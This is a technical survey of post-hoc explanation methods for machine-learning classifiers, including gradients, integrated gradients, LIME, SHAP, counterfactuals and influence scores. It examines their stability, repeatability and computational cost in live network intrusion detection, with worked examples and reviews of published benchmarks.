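# Robustness and Computational Cost of Post-hoc Explanations in Live Systems

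## Three kinds of post-hoc explanation and the demands of live use

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decision that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. The procedure and its settings together are called the explainer. Without changing the model, the explainer feeds it inputs, reads its outputs or their derivatives, and turns the results into something a person or another program can use. People use these explanations because many of the best-performing models, especially deep neural networks, compute with so many interacting numbers that listing them would not explain the decision.

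Much of the early work dealt with photographs, newsgroup posts and loan applications, where a slow explanation does little harm. Explanation is harder in systems that make decisions around the clock on incoming data, such as those used in network security.

### One alert, explained three ways

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises alerts about possible attacks. If the system uses a trained classifier, each exchange between two machines is usually represented as a flow, a row of numbers describing features such as packet count, packet sizes, duration and protocol. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) includes a flow from a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The flow has two packets totalling 1,162 bytes,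 sent within three microseconds, with no packets returned. Suppose the classifier flags this flow and an analyst wants to know why.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to one decision. The dataset has 32 features after cleaning, so the analyst would get 32 numbers, perhaps with a large positive one for packets per second, a smaller one for packet length, and values near zero for most of the rest.

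A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input on which the model would have decided differently. The standard illustration comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. For the flagged flow, Galwaduge and Samarabandu's explainer generated several alternatives meant to pass as normal traffic. Two of them look like this:

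| Feature | Flagged flow | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration (microseconds) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Packets per second | 666,668 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Longest packet sent (bytes) | 581 | 0 | 0 |
| Total bytes sent | 1,162 | 0 | 77,926 |

The counterfactuals clearly point to fewer packets, sent far more slowly, but the explainer has found inputs to the classifier that no network could produce. One packet in one microsecond is a million packets per second, not 0.04, and a flow whose longest packet has length zero cannot carry 77,926 bytes.

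An influence score estimates how the model's output would change if its developers removed a training example or gave it more weight. Here the analyst would receive a ranked list of old flows, perhaps headed by earlier floods that someone had labelled as attacks. Calculating the exact answer requires retraining the model once for every example, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Scores can be positive or negative. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a positive score to mean that deleting the example would lower the model's confidence in this prediction. The list need not contain only similar examples with the same label. When training a model to tell handwritten ones from sevens, Koh and Liang found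 an image of a seven in the training data that made the model less likely to recognise another seven.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Feature attributions are the most common of the three in security work. Let the input be $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, with one entry per feature, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the class of interest, here "attack". A forward pass runs an input through the model once to compute this score. A classifier often converts its raw scores into probabilities at the last step, and it matters which of the two the explainer uses. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the raw score for generating images typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

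The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay put. The plainest attribution is the gradient itself:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a model's score with respect to each pixel of a photograph and displayed the absolute values as an image called a saliency map. A neural network yields the whole gradient in one backward pass, so the method needs about as little computation as an explanation can. It requires a model with useful derivatives, which a decision-tree ensemble lacks because its score changes in steps.

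The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, so it can miss a feature's contribution when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a one-feature example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$. The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the score. Similarly, if the flagged flow's 667,000 packets per second is far beyond the rate at which the classifier becomes certain, a small change in the rate would not affect the score, and the feature that set off the alert would receive an attribution near zero.

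Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures change over a longer distance. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", and it adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the explainer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, and they advise checking the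 attributions' total against $f(x) - f(x')$.

Feature attributions depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives ½, while with the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

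A black image is a fairly natural baseline for photographs, but network flows have no such obvious choice. A row of zeros describes a flow with no packets and no protocol, and the straight line from it to a real flow passes through inputs that are even less realistic. Classifiers commonly encode the protocol as a set of binary features, one per protocol, with exactly one set to 1. Halfway along the line to a TCP flow, the TCP feature is 0.5. The classifier was never trained on such an input, yet its gradient there has the same weight in the sum as any other.

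### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients, only forward passes, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build the explanation in four steps. The explainer makes a large number of randomly altered copies $z$ of the input. It runs each copy through the model. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how far "nearby" reaches. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ to the model's scores on the copies:

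$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is a simplified description of the copy, such as which words of a text remain in it, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple, for instance by capping the number of features it uses. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. $g$ needs to match the model only near $x$, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no linear model can do so if the score is highly nonlinear close to the input. The user has to choose $\sigma$, the number of copies, the cap on features and how to alter the input, and the copies also depend on a random seed.

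The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players who arrive one after another. Applied to a model, the players are features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can arrive:

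$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Take a toy classifier with two features, packet rate and packet size, and invented scores. With neither feature known, the attack score is 0.1, the average over all traffic. Knowing only the rate raises it to 0.5, knowing only the size raises it to 0.2, and knowing both gives 0.9. There are two orders of arrival:

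- Rate, then size: the rate adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the size adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
- Size, then rate: the size adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the rate adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Averaging over the two orders gives the rate a Shapley value of (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 and the size a value of (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. These sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. The size contributes 0.1 when added first and 0.4 when added after the rate, and its Shapley value averages the two.

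In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley values in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected score given the known features. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that satisfy three conditions: the attributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. The theorem is a strong argument for the formula, but it does not specify $v$, which is the source of most of the practical difficulty.

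Shapley values are hard to compute from their definition for two reasons. First, 32 features give about 4.3 billion sets $S$, so for a general model the explainer has to sample them. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, does this with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, using weights chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every set were included. Second, most classifiers cannot accept an input with missing features. The usual workaround fills the gaps with values from other, "background" inputs, which is legitimate if features vary independently. The features of a flow do not, because packet rate is packet count divided by duration. Filling in one of these three from a different flow produces the same sort of impossible traffic as the counterfactuals above.

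Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the feature that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. They call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective".

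The differences between these methods are easy to see on real alerts. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to classify groups of alerts as "important" or "irrelevant", using alerts from the security operations centre that monitors Tallinn University of Technology's network. They then explained an important alert with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. LIME highlighted how rarely the alert's signature (the detection rule that fired) appeared among similar alerts, and how often that rule fires per day. SHAP highlighted the internal and external port numbers. Integrated gradients highlighted the signature's identity, an outlier label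 from a clustering program and a feature of the web traffic. DeepLIFT also highlighted the outlier label, with a negative sign.

Kalakoti and colleagues interpret this as broad agreement, because the features overlapped with five that the centre's analysts had named as important. That interpretation is reasonable but incomplete, because an analyst with ten minutes would start in a different place depending on which of the four charts was on the screen.

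### What live use adds

Two questions decide whether any of these explanations is usable in a running system. One is whether the explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a slightly different flow that the classifier treats the same way (stability), a second run of the same explainer on the same flow and model (repeatability), a few more samples, or a routine retraining of the classifier. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users tend to assume an explanation for one input carries over to inputs that look similar, and act wrongly when it does not. A new baseline can legitimately change the explanation because it changes the comparison itself, but a bar chart of attributions rarely shows which baseline was used.

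An explainer in a live system must also finish within the time and memory available. Influence scores add a storage requirement, because the explainer needs access to the training data or something computed from it.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) ran LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on four intrusion-detection datasets, once in a standard configuration and once in a version designed to respect the rules of network traffic. In six of twelve pairings of dataset and classifier, standard LIME named exactly the same top features on every run. When the researchers redrew LIME's altered copies of each input from realistic values and repaired those that broke protocol rules, the average overlap between runs in these six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. They made both changes together,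 so the experiment does not separate their effects. Still, it shows that perfect repeatability can result from how an explainer draws its copies, and is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

The timings were just as uneven. In the rule-respecting versions, DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation on average, and integrated gradients took 54.6 milliseconds. LIME took about 1.7 seconds, and SHAP took between a quarter of a second and two seconds, depending on the classifier and dataset. A single process generating explanations one at a time would finish roughly 9,000 DeepLIFT explanations a minute, or 35 LIME explanations.

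Whether 35 a minute is enough, and how much wobble is tolerable, depends on who or what receives the explanation.

**A person reading an alert.** *From Detection to Response* (2026) observes that analysts often want to know why the classifier called a flow malicious before they act on it. They also face far more alerts than they can investigate. The explanation has to be short and arrive while the analyst is still deciding. An analyst who knows the network may notice when an explanation makes no sense, but is less likely to notice when it is plausible and wrong.

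In an **automatic response**, a program acts on the explanation without anyone reading it first. Galwaduge and Samarabandu turn counterfactuals into filtering rules, such as thresholds on header length and on counts of particular TCP flags, for networks meant to defend themselves without human help. They claim in the abstract that the rules filter out attacks effectively, but state in the discussion that they did not evaluate the filtering. This use places the highest demands on explanations, because any change in the explanation from one random seed to another also changes the firewall rule, and an attacker who can manipulate the explanation can use it to control the defence.

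**A later audit.** After a breach, investigators want to reconstruct why the system raised some alerts and missed others. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that analysts document the SHAP breakdown of individual predictions in forensic reports. It also warns that SHAP values show statistical, not causal, relationships between features and predictions, and cannot prove malicious intent. Speed hardly matters at this stage, but a second examiner should be able to obtain the same numbers. By then the operators may have retrained the classifier several times, so the examiner needs the alert, the old model, and the explainer's settings, random seed and background data.

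## What it means for an explanation to be stable

Stability is easiest to examine on a model small enough to explain by hand. Let the score be the larger of two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. This could be an alarm that combines a packet-rate detector with a packet-size detector and reports the higher reading. Two flows arrive, with readings (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). They are almost the same flow, and both score exactly 1.00. With zero as the baseline where one is needed, the attributions are:

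| Explainer | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The gradient is 1 for the larger input and 0 for the other. On the straight line from zero to the first point, $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$, so integrated gradients assigns $x_2$ an attribution of zero. $x_1$ contributes 1.00 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.505.

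An analyst using either gradient method would conclude that the first alert was entirely about packet rate and the second entirely about packet size. Ordinary neural networks can compute this maximum. They are built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that $\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$.

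### Four properties that come apart

People want explanations to have several properties, any of which can hold without the others. Stability is how similar explanations are across similar inputs, and repeatability is how similar they are across runs on the same input. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and agreement is how closely two explainers' results match on the same decision.

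The gradient of the max function is repeatable because it uses no random numbers, and faithful because it gives the exact rate at which the score responds to each input. But it is very unstable near a tie. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes the same distinction between repeatability and stability in image classifiers. LIME gave different maps on two runs over one photograph. Gradient methods return the same map every time, but can give drastically different maps for similar photographs.

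Now suppose an explainer estimates the Shapley values from a single random order of arrival. At (1.00, 0.99) it returns (1.00, 0) on some runs and (0.01, 0.99) on others, so its estimates are right on average but not repeatable. If the seed is fixed so that $x_1$ always arrives first, the explainer is stable, because moving to the second point changes its result only from (1.00, 0) to (0.99, 0.01).

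An explainer that returns (0.5, 0.5) for every input to every model is stable and repeatable but not faithful, and two such explainers would agree completely. Exact integrated gradients and exact Shapley values give different results for the input (1.00, 0.99), although neither contains an error, because they define "contribution" differently. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) are therefore too strict when they hold, in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, that all methods should give the same result for the same model and input.

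### Measuring how far an explanation moves

Write $E(x)$ for the attribution at input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

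The two flows are 0.014 apart. The gradient changes by 1.41 between them and the Shapley values change by 0.014, so the ratio of the change in the explanation to the distance between the flows is 100 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley values. If the gap between the readings shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, the gradient's ratio rises to 10,000, whereas the Shapley ratio never exceeds about 1.14 for positive inputs.

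For a real model, the worst neighbour has to be found by searching. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed the search 200 trial explanations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because those methods take longer to run. A search can understate the maximum instability but can't overstate it, so the smaller budget favoured LIME and SHAP. They still came out less stable than the gradient methods.

Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drops the division:

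$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|$$

Sensitivity stays finite wherever the attributions are bounded. For the gradient of the max function, it is 1.41 at any radius that reaches across the tie between inputs. Its weakness is that it depends on the attributions' scale, so halving all of an explainer's attributions also halves its sensitivity. Subhash and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw values across explainers.

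Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes instead. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\tfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)}\big\|_p}{\max\big(\big\|\tfrac{x - x'}{x}\big\|_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

where the division is feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. The Shapley values of the two flows give a ratio of about 2. The gradient gives no answer at all, because one of its attributions is zero and the formula divides by it.

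Two variants replace the change in the input with the change in the model's internal representation or in its raw output, on the reasoning that a model can reach the same label by a different route and a good explanation should reflect that. For the two flows, the output does not change, so the output variant divides by $\epsilon_{\min}$, and the result depends on the value the user picked for that constant. Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on credit, bail and income records, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 test cases. None was completely stable. The best was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

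Often people look only at the ranking. Let $T_k(E)$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions. The top-k overlap is the share the two explanations have in common, and Spearman's rank correlation, for $d$ features without ties, compares the whole order:

$$O_k = \frac{|T_k(E) \cap T_k(E')|}{k}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give $\rho = 1$ and reversed orders give $\rho = -1$. On the two flows, both the gradient and the Shapley values give $O_1 = 0$ and $\rho = -1$. A ranking measure does not distinguish a complete transfer of credit from a shift of 0.01, so it needs to be paired with a measure of the size of the change.

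### Which explainer is at fault

None of the three miscalculated. Suppose the analyst wants to know which reading would change the score if it rose slightly. At (1.00, 0.99), raising packet size by 0.005 leaves the score unchanged, while raising packet rate changes it. At the other flow, the reverse is true. The gradient's swap therefore reflects a real change in which detector the alarm uses.

Suppose the analyst instead wants to know whether the alert would still fire without the high packet rate. It would, since setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score only from 1.00 to 0.99. An analyst who took "all credit to packet rate" as the answer would be badly misled, and the Shapley values, which average over removals, are the better guide. The risk is greater with integrated gradients because its numbers add up to the score and so look like contributions. Its result also depends on the straight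 path, since a path that raised $x_2$ first would assign 0.99 to $x_2$.

Gradient methods can be unstable even when the model's score changes gradually. For example, the max function never changes by more than its inputs do, but its gradient jumps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves this instability for a related function, $|y_1 - y_2|$, where the credit to one feature jumps by 2 between points that are arbitrarily close together. It also proves that integrated gradients changes gradually if the model's gradient does. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) likewise links an explainer's robustness to the probability that the model is locally smooth.

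An engineer can find how much of the instability comes from the explainer by holding the input and model fixed and changing only the seed or the number of samples. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes another check, which alters the model without changing its behaviour, so that any change in the explanation is treated as a fault in the explainer. For integrated gradients with a modified weighting, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) separates the model's contribution from the explainer's algebraically, with one term for the model's response along the path and another for how the explainer divides that response among features.

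The settings can also hide instability in the model. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the two flows, the attributions move only from about (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). With a standard deviation of 0.001, they swap fully again. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a general bound for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The bound loosens as the model's gradients grow and tightens as the noise increases.

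Whether to smooth an explanation depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model should see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data may need an explanation more stable than the model. By that reasoning, the engineer who maintains the alarm should see the swap, but an analyst triaging alerts is probably better off without it.

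### Keeping the prediction fixed

If the classifier had called the second flow harmless, a different explanation would have been correct, since it would explain a different decision. A stability test that includes such pairs partly measures how easily the classifier's prediction changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff that a classifier labelled correctly with almost the same probability (0.7308 and 0.7307), yet the saliency maps looked remarkably different.

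Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark that compares explanations for an image and its altered copy only if the classifier's top predicted class is the same for both. They ran four image classifiers on about 70,000 images from three datasets and on copies altered in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, brightening, random noise and heavy JPEG compression.

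The benchmark covers LIME, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP) and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse heatmap, here often 7 by 7 cells, and then enlarges it to the size of the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the averages were:

| Explainer | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap (Jaccard) |
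|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

Structural similarity compares local patterns in two images. The Jaccard index is the number of features two top-100 lists share, divided by the number that appear on either list, so it runs lower than $O_k$. A Jaccard index of 0.314 corresponds to roughly 48 shared entries out of 100, and 0.060 to about 11. The rank correlations above are on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale them to run from 0 to 1, where unrelated rankings get 0.5, so the 0.603 they report for integrated gradients is a correlation of only 0.21.

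Grad-CAM ranked first on every dataset and classifier, probably partly because its maps are coarse. The benchmark compares maps position by position without rotating them back, so an explainer that perfectly tracked an object in a rotated image would still lose points, while a blurry map would lose fewer. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves compare the coarse grid to a filter that absorbs small disturbances.

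On average, only 34.5% of pairs passed the filter under noise, 30.9% under rotation and 0.1% under the sideways shift, so the scores mostly describe noise and rotation. The reported pass rates also conflict, since the highest rates listed for the five alterations average 41%, yet ImageNet's overall rate is listed as 63.3%. For COCO, a set of everyday scenes, the researchers gave each classifier a new output layer and apparently never trained it, so the predictions they held fixed there mean little.

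Agarwal and colleagues' 2022 formulas already required both inputs in a pair to have the same predicted label, although the newer work presents this condition as missing from earlier measures. The newer work adds a count of how many pairs meet this condition. Neither version detects the change when a flow's attack probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 but its label stays the same.

### A reliability index and a separability measure

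Two proposals from 2026 both promise a single number for how far to trust an explainer. The Explanation Reliability Index, from Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, is

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after a small, non-hostile change. There are versions for noise in the input, a redundant feature, a later checkpoint of the model, a shift in the data and the next step in a time series.

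Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, change nothing. They run the explainer 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a spread of attributions, and measure how far the spreads $p$ and $q$ of two features overlap:

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance between two spreads is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a threshold distance apart. The experiments use a threshold of 0.9.

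The reliability index, which measures stability between the two flows, is 0.41 for the gradient and 0.99 for the Shapley values. Both score a perfect 1 on separability, which measures the repeatability of a ranking, because an exact calculation never varies between runs. Separability is the relevant measure for an examiner who must reproduce an old explanation, and the reliability index is the relevant one for a monitor that compares successive flows.

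The index depends on the units used. With ordinary distance, expressing the same Shapley values in percentage points lowers their score from 0.99 to 0.41. However, Sengupta and colleagues report that the ranking of explainers hardly changed when they switched between three distance measures. Other results need more caution. The index does not exclude cases where the prediction changed. The explainer that does best, their own MCIR, has zero drift by construction. One SHAP entry shows a drift of −0.29, which is impossible for an average of non-negative distances.

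Conti and colleagues found SHAP more repeatable than LIME. With a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's on every record in a customer-churn and a diabetes dataset, on 74% of heart-disease records and on 96% of mobile-phone records. On churn and diabetes, SHAP took so many samples that its output was practically the same on every run. A faithful explainer can also have a low $k$, because a little sampling noise will swap two features that matter almost equally.

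### Whether a good explanation must be stable

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. When Sengupta and colleagues tested one, it scored a perfect 1.0 on the time-series version of their index, but a model built on its top-ranked features explained none of the variation in the target. The gradient multiplied by the input scored only 0.21, but a model built on its top features explained 87% of the variation.

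Stability does not have to cost faithfulness, however. Yeh and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by changing the input by a random amount $I$ and checking how well the attributions predict the change in the score:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the plain gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Sarpong and Commey see the real tension as between fidelity to the model at one point and fidelity averaged over the neighbourhood, and the max function requires a choice between the two.

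A constant explanation would fail a different kind of test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. An explanation that depends on what the model learned should change in both cases.

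The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The randomisation had scrambled the signs of the attributions, which a picture of their absolute values does not show.

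Later work has questioned how much these randomisation tests prove, partly because the result can depend on how similarity is measured. When Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a classifier, the correlation between integrated gradients maps before and after was 0.18 with signs kept and 0.61 with signs removed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap in its top tenth fell to 0.109, about what chance would give.

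The randomisation itself is also open to criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on how one draws the random weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is the main critique of randomising weights from the output layer down. According to the summary in *Playing the network backward* (2026), this procedure preserves the structure of the input and the scale of the network's activations, so explanations can stay similar for reasons unrelated to the explainer.

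Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. A typical test photograph has one centred object, which a trained model should use and any network would respond to, so similar maps from trained and random networks prove little. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to label the pair by the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained model but both pictures for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

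Passing a model-randomisation test seems to be weak evidence that an explainer works, since one that returned fresh random numbers each time would pass easily. A failure is still informative if the test includes a control to show how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting model, includes such a control by comparing the maps from randomised models with one another. Those maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's map.

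## How gradient-based explanations change when the input changes slightly

A classifier's score can stay the same while its gradient shifts towards different features. The inputs that receive a given score form a curve when there are two features, like a contour line on a map, and a surface of $d-1$ dimensions when there are $d$ features. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so moving the input along a bend in the surface changes the gradient's direction without changing the score.

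When the input moves along a contour of constant model output, how far the gradient turns depends on the contour's curvature and the distance travelled. On a circular contour of radius 1, a step of 0.01 turns the gradient by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.01, a step of 0.016 turns it by 90 degrees.

In the max function, the contour for a score of 1.00 is a right-angled corner, and the two nearly identical flows, (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), lie on different sides of it. The gradient is constant along each side and jumps by 90 degrees at the corner. Every ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at such kinks, and a large network has a great many.

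Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a bound. They replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

With a large $\beta$ this is almost identical to ReLU, and with a small $\beta$ it rounds off the kink. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at input $p$, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs with the same score, and provided the gradient does not vanish between them,

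$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. If the surface has deep folds, this path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so inputs that look alike may have very different gradients.

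The $\beta$ comes from the curvature of softplus. In the max function, for example, replacing the ReLU with softplus turns the corner into a curve with a maximum curvature of $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. At $\beta = 1$, the rescaled gradient changes by only 0.01 between the two flows, which is as much as the bound allows. As $\beta$ grows, the curve tightens back into a corner and the bound goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network. Reducing the curvature is therefore a possible remedy.

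### Searching for the worst neighbour

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how far the maps of real image classifiers can move. They searched for a change $\delta$ to a photograph that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

where $I$ is the saliency map, rescaled so that its values sum to 1, $D$ measures how much the map has changed, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. They used three versions of $D$. One rewards moving credit away from the $k$ pixels that were originally most important, one rewards shifting the map's centre of mass, and one rewards moving credit into a region that the attacker has chosen.

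The search took 300 small steps and kept the image that changed the explanation most while still getting the original label. Each step needed the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the researchers ran the search on a softplus copy of the network and tested the resulting images on the original.

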